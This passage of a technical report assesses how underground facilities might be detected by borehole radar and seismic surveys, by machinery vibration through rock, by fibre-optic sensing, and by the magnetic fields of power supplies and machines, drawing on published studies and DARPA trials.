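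A large bunker's depth may rule out most methods before a survey starts. Pringle and colleagues surveyed a two-level Cold War bunker in Scotland that extended 30 m underground. They judged it too large and deep for radar, induction or resistivity, and measured gravity instead.

### Working from boreholes

A borehole puts the instrument below the soil and close to the suspected hall. In a cross-borehole survey, the crew lowers a transmitter down one hole and a receiver down another, then raises them together and compares the signals received at each depth. The wave crosses the rock only once, whereas an echo recorded at the surface has to travel down and back. Between holes 30 m apart in rock with a resistivity of 1,000 Ω·m, a 100 MHz radar pulse keeps about 8% of its amplitude. A surface echo from 100 m down in the same rock would keep one twenty-millionth.

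An air-filled void makes the radar pulse arrive early, because the pulse takes about 150 nanoseconds to cross 20 m of granite but only 67 to cross 20 m of air. A water-filled void delays and weakens the pulse. Seismic waves usually arrive late and weak in either case, because they must travel more slowly through the air or water or go around the void.

The army tested this at Manatee Springs, Florida, where divers had mapped a flooded cave about 30 m down. The radar signal between two boreholes on either side of the cave changed at 27 m, near the top of the cave, and disappeared below 30 m. The seismic signal also faded, and waves bending around the cave revealed its height. Both signals were much steadier between boreholes in mostly solid rock nearby.

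The sideways range from a borehole is still limited. Ballard reported that radar pulses crossed more than 30 m of limestone, but concluded only that the method was effective for finding cavities at hole spacings up to at least 9 m. For seismic surveys, Ballard recommended no more than 15 m between holes. Ordinary instruments lowered into a single hole sensed at most 1 m into the surrounding rock. A borehole gravimeter in Colorado detected a 3 m tunnel 5 m away but missed it at 15 m.

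Drilling needs far more access than a surface survey because the crew has to bring a rig onto the land. Ballard advised drilling 15 m below the suspected tunnel. At the reference site, a 500 m line with holes every 30 m would need 18 holes about 130 m deep, or 2.3 km of drilling, which the owner would almost certainly notice.

If that line crossed the reference hall at right angles, a drill would also have a two-in-three chance of breaking straight into it, so the radar would mainly cover the remaining third of cases. For a tunnel 3 m wide, the chance of a direct hit is only one in ten, so measuring between the holes adds much more. Searchers used cross-borehole methods on similarly narrow tunnels under the Korean border.

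The practical depths below are for voids a few metres across, except where the table gives a different size.

| Method | Practical depth | Resolution | Best ground | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-penetrating radar | About 1 m in wet clay or loam; often 10 m in better ground; perhaps 30 m in dry sand or rock | 5 to 50 cm | Dry sand, dry rock, ice | Antenna close to the ground along every line |
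| Resistivity tomography | About 20 m | About one electrode spacing near the surface; coarser below | Uniform ground that conducts moderately well | Electrodes in the soil along a line several times longer than the depth |
| Low-frequency induction | Three diameters; ten or more in tests over two known tunnels | Several metres | Uniform, resistive rock with little groundwater or metal | Closely spaced sensors above the void |
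| Seismic reflection | Possibly 100 m or more for a hall 20 m wide | At 250 Hz, about 2 m in soil and 20 m in rock | Solid rock under thin soil, with little traffic | Geophones and a seismic source on the surface |
| Surface waves | About 10 m | Several metres | Flat, quiet ground | Geophones and a seismic source on the surface |
| Cross-borehole radar | Depth of the holes, which must be within about 9 to 30 m of each other | About 1 m | Resistive rock | Drilling on both sides of the void |
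| Cross-borehole seismic | Depth of the holes, which must be within about 15 m of each other | A few metres | Rock below the water table | Drilling on both sides; often water in the holes |

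## Can machinery be heard through rock?

Geophones can also record vibrations from a facility's own machines, without a hammer or explosives. Pumps, fans and transformers vibrate for as long as they run, and hard rock can carry those vibrations for hundreds of metres. The main uncertainty is how much of a machine's vibration enters the rock. Hardly anyone has published measurements of this at real underground sites, and the best measurements suggest the amount may be very small.

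### Where the tones come from

A tonal is a steady vibration or sound at one frequency. No rotor is perfectly balanced, so a rotating machine pushes on its mounts once per turn, producing a tonal at the shaft rate. A fan also disturbs the air each time a blade passes a fixed strut, at the blade rate, which is the shaft rate multiplied by the number of blades. A transformer's steel core changes length very slightly when magnetised. The magnetic field peaks twice in each mains cycle, so the core hums at twice the mains frequency. The US military noise manual *TM 5-805-4/AFJMAN 32-1090* lists transformer tones at 120, 240, 360, 480 and 600 Hz for a 60 Hz supply.

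| Machine | What sets the frequency | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pump, or chiller (a machine that cools water) | Turns per second | 1,450 turns a minute: 24.2 Hz |
| Fan | Turns per second × number of blades | 8 blades at 150 turns a minute: 20 Hz |
| Diesel generator | Turns per second × half the number of cylinders (four-stroke engine) | 12 cylinders at 1,500 turns a minute: 150 Hz |
| Transformer | Twice the mains frequency | 100 Hz on a 50 Hz supply |

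Most industrial motors are induction motors, which turn slightly slower than the magnetic field that drives them. On a 50 Hz supply, their shafts usually turn at just below 25 or 50 Hz. *Characterization of the Virgo Seismic Environment* (Accadia, Acernese and colleagues, 2011) reports this pattern at Virgo, a vibration-sensitive gravitational-wave detector near Pisa. It traces tones at 47.1 and 48.8 Hz to water pumps, and tones at 24.2 and 48.9 Hz to chillers.

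Some machines hardly produce tones. Chai, Maceira and Marcillo (2021), in *Seismo-acoustic Characteristics of HFIR Cooling Tower Fans and Pumps*, studied the cooling tower of the High Flux Isotope Reactor, a research reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The tower's fans produced clear tones, but the pumps beside it shook the ground across a broad band, mostly from 5 to 50 Hz. Broadband vibration is harder to separate from background noise than a tone is.

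### From the machine to the sensor

Vibration passes from a machine through its mounts to the floor, and then through rock and usually some soil to the sensor. Pipes also carry some of it. Airborne sound in the hall shakes the walls too, but only about one part in 8,000 of its power enters the rock.

The coupling efficiency, ε, is the fraction of a machine's acoustic power that enters the ground as waves. Happer and colleagues estimate how fast the ground vibrates at the sensor as

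A ≈ 2.5 µm/s × (100 m/R) × √(εP/1 W) × e^(−αfR/c)

Here A is the ground's speed in micrometres per second, R is the distance, P is the acoustic power in watts, f is the frequency and c is the wave speed. The factor 100 m/R accounts for the wave weakening as it spreads out, and the exponential accounts for absorption by the ground.

The absorption coefficient α equals π/Q, where Q, the quality factor, is higher in ground that absorbs less energy. A wave loses about 10% of its amplitude per wavelength if Q is 30, and 27% if Q is 10. Happer and colleagues take 10 to 30 as typical near the surface. Q can be lower in city soil. *Urban Sensing Using Existing Fiber-Optic Networks* (2024) estimated it at 6, 8 and 14 in three districts of San Jose, California, from the vibrations of passing trucks.

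Happer and colleagues put a geophone's own noise at −50 dB relative to 1 (µm/s)² per hertz, which is about 0.0032 µm/s in a band 1 Hz wide. At 100 m without absorption, the signal matches that noise when 2.5 × √(εP) = 0.0032, so εP is 1.6 microwatts (µW). Pumping the reference site's cooling water might take 100 kW, and one part in 60 billion of that power would match the geophone's noise if it entered the ground at a single frequency.

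Ground noise between 10 and 100 Hz ranges from −40 dB at a noisy site to −80 dB at a very quiet one. Its amplitude is about three times that of the geophone's noise at the noisy site and about a thirtieth at the very quiet one.

### Hard rock and soft soil

Absorption matters much more at longer distances. For a 60 Hz tone 1 km away, the formula gives these results:

| Ground | Wave speed | Q | Amplitude left after absorption | Power into the ground to match geophone noise in 1 Hz |
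|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | – | – | 100% | 160 µW |
| Hard rock | 5,000 m/s | 30 | 28% | 2 milliwatts (mW) |
| Soft soil | 500 m/s | 30 | 0.0003% | 13 MW |
| Soft soil | 500 m/s | 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ % | More than the Sun's output |

The ground absorbs a fixed share of the wave's energy in each cycle, so the total loss depends on how many cycles the wave goes through on the way. At 60 Hz the wavelength is 83 m in the rock and 8.3 m in the soil, so the wave goes through 12 cycles in the rock and 120 in the soil. Even if the soil had the same Q as the rock, machinery would need more power than the whole reference site draws to be heard through it.

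The rock figure is somewhat too low because the formula's constant of 2.5 µm/s suits soft ground. Hard rock is denser and stiffer, so the same power moves it about a third as much, and 20 mW is more realistic. The soil figures are too high for most real places, since waves would usually take a faster path through the rock underneath. Thin soil has little effect, and 5 m of the worse soil above the reference hall would reduce the tone by only 17%.

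Happer and colleagues advise placing sensors within 200 to 600 m of a machine in rock, or 20 to 60 m in soil, to get reliable records at 250 Hz. Those distances equal Q wavelengths, the distance at which about 4% of the amplitude remains. By the same rule, a 60 Hz tone would travel between 800 m and 2.5 km in rock, and a 1 Hz tone could travel 150 km if Q were 30.

### Extracting and locating a steady tone

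A tone's power is concentrated at one frequency, while noise is spread over many. An analyst who records for T seconds can isolate a band about 1/T Hz wide, in which the noise amplitude is proportional to 1/√T. Compared with a 1 Hz band, a 100-second recording therefore raises the ratio of the tone's amplitude to the noise by a factor of 10, and an hour-long recording raises it by a factor of 60. In theory, recording for an hour would reduce the 20 mW needed at 1 km to about 6 µW.

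The tone would have to stay within 0.0003 Hz for the whole hour, which a motor is unlikely to do because its speed changes with its load. The mains frequency also drifts, often by hundredths of a hertz. A transformer's hum follows that drift exactly, so an analyst who recorded the mains at a wall socket on the same grid could correct for it. This correction would not work if the facility generated its own power.

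An array of geophones helps in a similar way. The analyst shifts the recordings to allow for the wave's travel time to each geophone, then adds them together. With 100 geophones, the signal grows 100-fold, but noise that is unrelated from one geophone to the next grows only tenfold. However, the hum from a nearby factory reaches every geophone too. The array can separate that hum from the facility's signal only if the two arrive from different directions or at different speeds.

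Happer and colleagues say that locating a source requires at least three sensors. They recommend many more, spread out so that the source lies beneath the array. They expect an accuracy of about one wavelength, or 20 to 50 m for tones of 100 to 250 Hz in rock. Estimates of depth are less certain than those of horizontal position because they depend more on how wave speed varies underground.

A steady tone also has no onset whose arrival can be timed. Its phase repeats every wavelength, so phase measurements from widely spaced sensors can match several source positions equally well. Chai and colleagues used signal strength instead. They placed 24 sensors around the Oak Ridge cooling tower, up to 120 m away, and calculated how strong a pump's vibration should be at each sensor for every possible pump position on a 1 m grid. The best matches formed half a ring, about 15 m in radius and 5 m wide,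 around the sensor with the strongest signal. The pump was within this half-ring, but it was at the surface and about 15 m from a sensor.

Loudness can mislead a search, because a strong signal might come from a nearby machine or from a more distant one whose vibrations travel well through the rock. *First results from a borehole network for the seismic characterization* (2026) describes seven months of recordings from four underground stations at a proposed site for the Einstein Telescope, a planned European gravitational-wave detector. Passing disturbances affected some stations much more than others, and the researchers concluded that a realistic model would have to include the local geology.

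Putting the sensors in boreholes avoids much of the noise from wind and traffic. *Terrestrial Gravity Fluctuations* (2015) reports that underground sites are orders of magnitude quieter above about 1 Hz than a surface building at the Virgo gravitational-wave detector. Vibration from a deep hall would still reach the sensors and would not have to cross the soil.

### Machines at the surface

Marcillo and Maccarthy reported in *Detection and localization of low frequency industrial noise* (2018) that sensors can pick up industrial vibrations from several tens of kilometres away. Their later paper, *Mapping seismic tonal noise in the contiguous United States* (2020), used a year of data from each of 1,732 seismic stations and found about 1.5 million sequences of tones, an average of 2.4 a day at each station. Anyone doing a blind search for one hidden facility would have to explain or discard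 them all.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary pumps. The most common tones were between 0.9 and 5.5 Hz, where absorption is weak, and the likely sources included wind turbines and hydroelectric plants. In the Seismological Society of America's *Mapping Industrial "Hum" in the U.S.* (2019), Marcillo also named large water-pumping stations as sources, but said the team was not looking at anything as small as a home air conditioner. A 100 kW pump at 24 Hz is between a large pumping station and a home air conditioner in size, and would be harder to hear at a distance than a wind farm.

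Measurements at Virgo, a gravitational-wave detector, are a better guide to ordinary building machinery. Accadia and colleagues placed a seismometer near suspected machines for about a day at a time and looked for tones that also appeared on a second seismometer near the detector. They followed a 24.2 Hz tone from a chiller to a building 80 m away, and a 19.3 Hz tone from computer fans to a floor 105 m away, where its amplitude was 3.6 times lower. Another chiller's tone became 15 times weaker over 10 m, so distance was a poor predictor of how much a tone weakened. They suspected that the first chiller's tone travelled between buildings through rigid water pipes rather than soil.

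The Oak Ridge reactor shows what sensors can reveal about a plant's activity. It runs at a nominal 85 MW, close to the larger variant of the reference site, and releases its heat through the cooling tower. *The local seismoacoustic wavefield of a research nuclear reactor* (2020) reports that a 21.4 Hz tone and its multiples appeared in both the ground and the air when the reactor reached 90% of full power. Chai and colleagues' measurements suggest that fans were the source. One fan running at 80% speed produced tones at multiples of 17 Hz, which would become multiples of 21.2 Hz at full speed.

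*Monitoring Operational States of a Nuclear Reactor Using Seismo-Acoustic Signatures* describes software that used data from one station about 50 m from a reactor to tell whether the reactor was on or off, with an accuracy of 0.98. It was less accurate at estimating the power level. The researchers trained the software on records from the same reactor, and nobody would have such records for a secret site.

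If the reference site sent its heat to coolers on the surface, their fans would produce similar tones without any rock in the way. Microphones might pick up these tones better than geophones, because the fans at Oak Ridge stood out more clearly in the air than in the ground. Chai and colleagues also ran two pumps inside the reactor's main building, but saw no sign of them on any of the 24 seismic sensors.

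### Machines underground

The most informative public measurements of buried machinery come from KAGRA, a Japanese gravitational-wave detector at least 200 m inside a mountain of gneiss, a hard rock. In late 2019, Badaracco, De Rossi and colleagues moved a seismometer along the detector's tunnels (*The KAGRA underground environment and lessons for the Einstein Telescope*, 2021). Near the central hall, they recorded strong vibration between 20 and 100 Hz from a clean-room compressor. At the next position, 35 m farther away, they saw no clear sign of it.

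This surprised Badaracco and colleagues, because natural vibration at KAGRA is extremely weak and machinery ought to stand out. The ventilation and cryogenic cooling systems did not produce significant seismic disturbances either. They thought that sound from the compressor might have shaken only the floor nearby, or the seismometer itself. They suggested that machines on stiff rock transfer less energy to the ground than machines on a concrete slab over soil, as at Virgo. KAGRA's machines may also be quieter.

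The stiff-rock explanation makes physical sense. If a machine shakes the ground with a given force, the power it radiates is inversely proportional to the ground's density and to the cube of the wave speed. Waves travel ten times faster in hard rock than in soil, so although hard rock carries vibration well, the machine radiates roughly a thousandth as much power into it as into soil.

KAGRA is therefore a reason not to assume a high coupling efficiency for the reference site. If the site's 100 kW pump puts 10 mW into the rock at 60 Hz, a geophone 100 m above it would receive a signal about 20 times the instrument's own noise in a 1 Hz band, and would detect it within seconds at a quiet site. If the pump puts in only 10 µW, the signal would fall below that noise, and detecting it would require a long recording or a large array. Choosing between these cases requires measurements of real machines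 in rock.

However, the KAGRA study did not test detection from the surface, because its seismometer was in the tunnels. Badaracco and colleagues wanted to know whether machine noise would disturb the detector, so they did not need to search hours of data for the faintest tone. Very few measurements from directly above a working underground hall have been published.

In Duckworth's talk *Counter Underground Facilities*, from about 2004, DARPA said it had proved that acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic signals could reveal a facility's function and level of activity. It planned to test a prototype that year at stand-in facilities in two difficult environments. Duckworth said the sensors were limited by background clutter rather than by wind or their own noise, but gave no ranges or detection rates.

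### Listening to the digging

Excavation is much louder than normal operation. Happer and colleagues report that a tunnel-boring machine 3.4 m in diameter, running at 1 MW, moved the ground 50 m above it by several micrometres at frequencies below 100 Hz. A movement of 3 µm at 10 Hz would mean a peak speed of 190 µm/s, about 60,000 times a geophone's noise in a 1 Hz band. Such a signal should be detectable several kilometres away through good rock.

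Locating a boring machine every day with a sensor array also reveals the tunnel's route as it advances. Happer and colleagues considered vibration sensing especially valuable during boring, and wanted researchers to show that ordinary geophones could locate the machine to within 10 m.

The reference hall is too wide for an ordinary boring machine, so its builders would probably use explosives. If each blast advanced the excavation by 3 m, the hall's 200 m length would take at least 67 blasts. A blast is easier to locate than a steady tone because sensors can time its sharp beginning. But quarries and mines blast too, and North Korea hid its tunnel blasting behind artillery practice, according to Happer and colleagues. The sensors must also be in place before the work ends, because there may be no archive of vibrations recorded close enough to help, as there is of satellite images.

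### Lasers and optical fibres

A laser vibrometer measures vibration without touching the ground. It shines a laser at a surface and detects how the surface's movement changes the frequency of the reflected light. A surface moving at 1 µm/s shifts the frequency of light from a common infrared laser by only about 2 Hz out of 280 trillion, so small disturbances in the air can strongly affect the measurement.

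Happer and colleagues cite tests in which the vibrometer's noise was 30 dB above a geophone's in the best conditions and 50 to 60 dB above it in turbulent daytime air. Ignoring absorption, detecting a buried machine from 100 m away requires it to put 1.6 µW into the ground with a geophone, but 1.6 mW with a vibrometer in the best conditions and as much as 1.6 W in the worst. They judge ordinary vibrometers impractical for measuring ground vibration from more than a fraction of a kilometre away.

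Vents, ducts and pipes are better targets than the ground because they can vibrate much more. The company Litton Systems measured the vibration of an exhaust stack that served underground generators, and also detected a boring machine from the surface about 50 m above it. Litton's engineers thought that drones or even satellites might be able to make such measurements of some targets. The results impressed Happer and colleagues, but they pointed out that a well-hidden facility may not have an exposed stack.

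Reflectors on the ground can reduce the effect of turbulence. In one test over 200 m, the laser compared a reflector fixed to the ground with another isolated from the ground's vibration. The noise was still 15 dB above a geophone's in calm air and about 30 dB above it in turbulent air. Someone also has to place the reflectors, and Happer and colleagues noted that a geophone with a small transmitter would probably work better in the same spot.

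Optical fibre can cover longer distances. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) explains that an instrument at one end sends light pulses down the fibre and records faint reflections from tiny imperfections in the glass. Vibration stretches or squeezes the fibre, which changes the reflections. The delay of each reflection shows which part of the fibre moved, so an unused telephone or internet cable can act as a long line of sensors.

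A research network in Hamburg has recorded machines using fibre-optic cable. In *Distributed Acoustic Fiber Sensing for Research Campuses and Large Scientific Infrastructures* (2025), pumps appear as stripes at fixed positions along the cable, while moving vehicles and waves appear as sloping lines. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Environmental Monitoring, and Newtonian Noise Mitigation* (2025) shows ventilation fans switching on and off in the tunnel of the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser. The fibre was on a rack inside the tunnel, so the test does not show that a cable on the surface could detect the fans through the ground.

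Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks* that the contact between cable and soil also matters. A fibre lying loosely in a plastic duct may pick up much less vibration than one packed tightly in earth. An existing cable follows the route its owner chose, which may not pass near the suspected hall.

### Knowing what a machine serves

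A tone can reveal how fast a machine turns, but many unrelated machines turn at the same speed. At Virgo, two chillers in different places both produced 48.9 Hz. Mains hum is even less distinctive. Teague and colleagues note that in coastal waters, ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations all produce tones in the same narrow band, so detecting 100 or 120 Hz does little to identify the source.

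Timing can also help identify a machine. Accadia and colleagues identified one Virgo chiller because its vibration came and went every 42 minutes, in step with the temperature of the water it cooled. Over weeks, an analyst might count a facility's pumps, see whether they run at night and estimate how its cooling varies. If the cooling never drops, the facility's heat load is probably constant, but the analyst could not tell from the tones whether the heat comes from computers, centrifuges or something else.

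Happer and colleagues saw little value in merely recognising an exhaust fan, but thought locating it could reveal a duct or entrance. Duckworth raised the harder problem of telling a hospital from a hostile bunker when both are running on emergency power. Duckworth expected this to require several types of measurement, because both would have much the same generators, pumps and fans.

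## Can a facility's power supply be detected magnetically?

Any wire carrying a current produces a magnetic field. At 50 Hz the skin depth is about 2 km in rock of 1,000 Ω·m, so the 100 m of rock above the reference hall hardly weakens the field. A surveyor standing over the site's supply cable could probably detect its field. The machines inside the hall are much harder to detect, and in both cases the rest of the grid produces a field at the same frequency.

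### Why three currents nearly cancel

The field at a distance r from a long straight wire is

B = μ₀I/(2πr) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ × I/r

Here B is in tesla (T), I is the current in amperes and r is in metres. μ₀ is the magnetic permeability of empty space, and air and most rock have nearly the same permeability. An alternating current's field reverses with the current, so a 50 Hz supply produces a 50 Hz field.

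Large sites take their power through three wires, called phases, whose currents peak a third of a cycle apart. Each wire carries a current of P/(√3V), where P is the power and V is the voltage between wires. At 33 kV, the reference site's 10 MW needs about 175 A per phase. One wire alone would produce 350 nanotesla (nT) at 100 m, which is easy to measure.

But the three currents add up to zero at every instant. When one phase is at its peak of 247 A, the other two each carry 124 A in the opposite direction. If all three wires were in the same place, their fields would cancel completely. Real wires are spaced apart, so one is slightly nearer the observer than the others and a small field remains. This field is proportional to the spacing and falls with distance r as 1/r².

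The field of a compact machine falls faster still, as 1/r³, because its current flows in small closed loops and the fields from opposite sides of each loop nearly cancel. A loop's strength is its dipole moment m, the current multiplied by the area it encloses, in A m². The field beside the loop is about 10⁻⁷ × m/r³.

A cable's field falls as 1/r only if some of its current returns by another route, such as the soil or a water pipe. If 1% of the current does so at the reference site, the cable carries a net current of 1.75 A, which produces 3.5 nT at 100 m. Unequal loads alone do not cause a net current, although it is often called imbalance. On a three-wire line with no neutral, the currents still sum to zero unless some of the current leaks away. The 1% is an assumption, and a well-built supply might have much less.

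The table gives fields in picotesla (pT), or thousandths of a nanotesla.

| Source | Falls as | Field at 100 m | Field at 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net current of 1.75 A | 1/r | 3,500 pT | 350 pT |
| Balanced overhead line, wires 1 m apart | 1/r² | 6,100 pT | 61 pT |
| Balanced cable, cores 5 cm apart | 1/r² | 210 pT | 2 pT |
| Machine with a moment of 1 A m² | 1/r³ | 0.1 pT | 0.0001 pT |

Twisting the cores around each other would reduce the cable's balanced field much further, leaving mainly the net current.

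The field does not grow in proportion to the power, because bigger sites usually take a higher voltage and so need less current per megawatt. The 100 MW variant would draw about 440 A per phase at 132 kV, only 2.5 times as much as the smaller site.

### Mapping power lines from the air

Happer and colleagues were briefed on airborne magnetic sensors for mapping power grids. The sensors had a sensitivity of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ T per root hertz, or 0.05 pT of noise in a 1 Hz band. According to the briefing, the sensors could detect power lines up to 40 km away and 100 m below the ground, with a resolution of 5 m from a height of 100 m.

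The claim about depth is reasonable. An aircraft 100 m up would be 200 m from a cable buried at 100 m, and the balanced cable in the table would produce 54 pT there, about 1,000 times the sensor's noise. The 5 m figure can only be how accurately the sensor locates a single line. From 200 m away, the field of a line with a net current is nearly 700 m wide at half its peak, so two cables 5 m apart would look like one.

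The claimed 40 km range requires more favourable conditions. By the 1/r formula, a net current of 1.75 A would produce 9 pT at that distance, but the formula ignores the current returning through the ground. In ground of 100 Ω·m, the returning current acts roughly as if it flowed 900 m down, and at 40 km its field cancels most of the cable's, leaving about 0.2 pT. That is still four times the sensor's noise, so the range is possible for a line with a large net current in a district with no other power lines, but it is unrealistic for a well-balanced cable. Happer and colleagues listed a standoff of only about 100 m for power-line methods in their summary table, though that figure may refer to measuring a line's current rather than finding the line.

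Later public work has not tested detection at anything near 40 km. *Detection and location of underground cables using magnetic field measurements*, from the University of Southampton, reports useful results in uncluttered places. *Underground Power Cable Detection and Inspection Technology Based on Magnetic Field Sensing* (2014) describes a way to map several cables at once from ground level, and to check whether they are working, without injecting a signal. Both are meant for engineers standing roughly above the cable. *Remote passive detection of failed power lines*, a 2011 patent by Coleman, Dorfman and colleagues, describes a three-axis sensor for estimating a line's current and power flow from a distance, but a patent is not a field test. Another patent document, *Method of Autonomous Power Line Detection, Avoidance, Navigation, and Inspection*, notes that simple magnetic or electric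 sensors can easily fail near three-phase lines.

Flying also makes the measurement harder. The Earth's field is about 50,000 nT, and a sensor that measures the field in one direction records a change whenever it tilts. A 50 Hz vibration that rocks the sensor by a billionth of a radian produces a false signal of about 0.05 pT, as large as the sensor's noise. In *Experimental Demonstration of Underground Structure Characterization Using Sensitive Magnetic Sensors*, a report for the US Air Force, Ganguly (1999) suggested measuring all three directions and combining them into a total field, which does not depend on the sensor's orientation but contains less information about the source.

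### Lightning and the grid

Even a perfect sensor would record natural magnetic noise. This noise comes from lightning, mostly near the equator, and from electric currents in the upper atmosphere, mostly near the poles. It travels around the world between the ground and the ionosphere. Around 50 Hz, it usually amounts to a few tenths of a picotesla in a 1 Hz band, several times the airborne sensor's own noise.

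Happer and colleagues thought a searcher could suppress some of this noise. The natural disturbances should be mainly horizontal, so a sensor that measures the vertical field would pick up less of them. Rotating machinery should also produce a field whose direction rotates, whereas the field from lightning may not. They had no data on the second point and proposed measuring it.

Neither idea helps much with interference from the grid. A large transmission line carrying 1,000 A, with its wires 10 m apart, produces about 3.5 nT at 1 km even when perfectly balanced, the same as the reference site's net current produces at 100 m. The line has three phases, so its field also rotates. At 10 km it may still produce some tens of picotesla, as much as the reference site's balanced cable produces at about 250 m or its net current at a few kilometres.

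Long recordings reduce natural noise, but they strengthen the hum of every cable on the same grid equally, so a searcher has to tell the cables apart by position. This means flying parallel lines and looking for a narrow peak that continues from one line to the next. A peak leading into an apparently empty mountainside would be an excellent clue, but around a town there would be hundreds of peaks with ordinary explanations.

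Geology also complicates the map, because power-line fields drive currents in the ground that depend on its resistivity. A USGS geophysicist oversaw the building of the first airborne power-line receiver, which surveyors used to map resistivity. The ground response they measured is clutter in a search for cables.

### Finding the machines themselves

Happer and colleagues first considered a machine with a dipole moment of 1 A m², equivalent to 1 A flowing around a square metre. It produces 10⁻¹⁶ T at 1 km, which they thought commercial induction coils could detect after about 100 seconds of recording. That looks optimistic, because after 100 seconds the noise of the airborne sensor they described would still be 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ T, 50 times the signal, and natural noise would be several times higher than that. If the natural noise is 0.3 pT in a 1 Hz band, reducing it to the level of the signal would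 take more than three months of recording, and no motor keeps a steady enough speed for that long.

At 100 m the same machine's field is a thousand times as strong, and ten seconds of recording would reduce the natural noise to the level of that field. A sensor on the ground above the reference hall might therefore detect the machine in a very quiet place.

The wiring could easily be a stronger source than the machines. At 400 V, the hall's equipment would draw more than 14,000 A per phase in total. A single feed carrying 1,000 A, with conductors 10 cm apart for 20 m, would have a magnetic moment of roughly 2,000 A m² and produce a field of 200 pT at 100 m. But electricians often run the conductors much closer together and inside steel, which might reduce the field by a factor of ten or a hundred.

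These guesses differ by a factor of 2,000, which changes the detection range about 13-fold. Happer and colleagues therefore wanted someone to measure the fields around ordinary commercial machines before anyone designed a detector. They also wanted to know the shape of the fields, because fields from sources more complicated than a simple loop fade as 1/r⁴ or faster. They rated power-line monitoring as promising but passive detection of machinery as uncertain, and that assessment still seems fair.

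In one of the few public experiments, *Remote detection of rotating machinery with a portable atomic magnetometer* (Marmugi, Gori and colleagues, 2017), a rubidium-vapour sensor in a room with no magnetic shielding detected a small 24-volt fan from up to about 2 m away. A 17 cm wall containing concrete, pipes and mains wiring made no difference. By the 1/r³ law, a machine 100 m away would need a magnetic moment 125,000 times the fan's to give the same signal. The researchers pointed out that industrial motors are far stronger than the fan, but they did not test one.

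The fan that Marmugi and colleagues tested ran on direct current and produced a tone at 170 Hz, well clear of the mains frequency. Their electric drill ran on alternating current and, whatever its speed, produced peaks at 100, 200 and 300 Hz, where the building's wiring already produced peaks. They could tell when the drill was on only because those peaks grew. At an unfamiliar site, nobody would know how high the peaks were with the machines off.

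### What the current reveals

A searcher who finds the supply line can learn more by measuring it at close range. Happer and colleagues proposed attaching small sensors to cables, insulators or towers. The sensors would be powered by the line's field and report by radio or by modulating a reflected laser beam. A tiny drone might clip one around an overhead wire. For measurements from farther away, they suggested listening for radio noise from electrical discharges on the line, which depends on the weather, or using radar to measure how magnetic forces shake the cables. They expected the cables to move by 0.01 to 1 mm, and nobody had yet shown that radar could use these movements.

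If the searcher knows the voltage, the size of the current shows how much power the site uses. Changes in the current show working hours, shutdowns and the starting of large motors, which can briefly draw several times their normal current. A steady 175 A through nights and holidays would suggest machines that run continuously.

The waveform can indicate the type of load. A motor connected directly to the mains draws a fairly smooth current, but a rectifier, which converts alternating to direct current, often draws it in pulses. These pulses add harmonics, which are multiples of the mains frequency. A common type of three-phase rectifier on a 50 Hz supply adds harmonics at 250 and 350 Hz. Harmonics could suggest that the load is mostly electronic, but centrifuges and computers both run from electronic converters, and good converters filter out most of the harmonics. The waveform is therefore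 more useful for ruling out a purpose than for establishing one.

### Direct current and local generators

A direct-current feed produces no 50 Hz field. At 50 kV, the reference site would need 200 A. If the outgoing and return conductors lie 10 cm apart, they produce a steady field of 0.4 nT at 100 m, much smaller than the variation caused by rock. If the current returns through the ground instead, the field at that distance is about 400 nT, which is easy to detect. *Removal of DC power-line magnetic-field effects from airborne total magnetic-field measurements* (2000) describes a line near Gävle, Sweden, that affected an aerial survey so strongly that researchers could estimate the line's position from the data. The geophysicist Milsom considers direct-current lines a far worse nuisance for magnetic surveys than ordinary power lines.

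Repeated surveys could help find a direct-current cable, because its magnetic field changes with the load while the rock's stays the same. Converters inside the hall may also produce alternating fields.

A facility that generates its own power needs no feed from the grid, so passive cable locators would find nothing outside. *Underground Utilities*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, explains that these locators need a current in the line. But the frequency of a generator that is not connected to the grid also drifts. If it runs at 50.04 Hz while the grid is at 50.00 Hz, a recording of about half a minute can separate the two, which solves the searcher's worst problem with background hum. Diesel generators producing 10 MW would also need some 65,000 litres of fuel a day, about two road tankers, and their exhaust would be detectable.

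### Steel in the Earth's field

Steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field even when the power is off. Ganguly's company detected a steel rod 1.8 m long and 2.5 cm thick from 21 m away, and Ganguly expected tunnel linings and reinforced concrete to be detectable from more than 100 m. Happer and colleagues called the same approach "especially unpromising" because of natural variation in the rock.

Both can be right. Because the signal falls as 1/r³, about 190 m of the same rod would give the same signal at 100 m, and a reinforced hall would contain far more steel than that. However, the rod's signal was probably only about a tenth of a nanotesla. Rocks rich in magnetite can change the field by hundreds of nanotesla over the width of the hall, and at 100 m the steel's signal is just as broad, so its width wouldn't distinguish it from theirs. The signals from reinforcing bars magnetised in different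 directions also partly cancel. A static survey might work over weakly magnetic limestone, but in basalt or many granites the rock's signal would hide the steel's.

### DARPA's flights

The most relevant trials were American, and their results are mostly unpublished. In the 2004 talk on DARPA's ground sensors, Duckworth also announced test flights for an airborne version, the Low-Altitude Airborne Sensor System. A manned aircraft would tow magnetic, electric and acoustic sensors over underground facilities in rural mountains and over an urban area where the team could vary the power supply. Duckworth expected that it would be hard to infer the layout from the measured field, because a simple model of the wiring would have to represent "a hairy mess of equipment and tangled runs".

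DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2008) reports that the agency had tested a prototype on a drone and tried ways to isolate the magnetometer from vibration and interference. DARPA planned a demonstration against a relevant facility in fiscal year 2009. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) gives no result from the planned demonstration. Every achievement listed for the system in 2009 concerns gravity gradiometers, and the budget falls from $12.2 million to $3.5 million the next year. Gravity was still the focus in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011).

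The passive magnetic work may have failed, or succeeded and become secret. The 2010 budget also includes a new classified line of $39 million for sensors, with no description. A related project sent electromagnetic energy into the ground and measured the response from a helicopter. DARPA found that both the project's energy sources and its sensor noise limited performance, and the project received no money after 2010. A passive system would also need low-noise sensors in flight, so this is a modest reason for doubt. The 40 km claim comes from a briefing, and no detection range over a working underground site has been published to support it.

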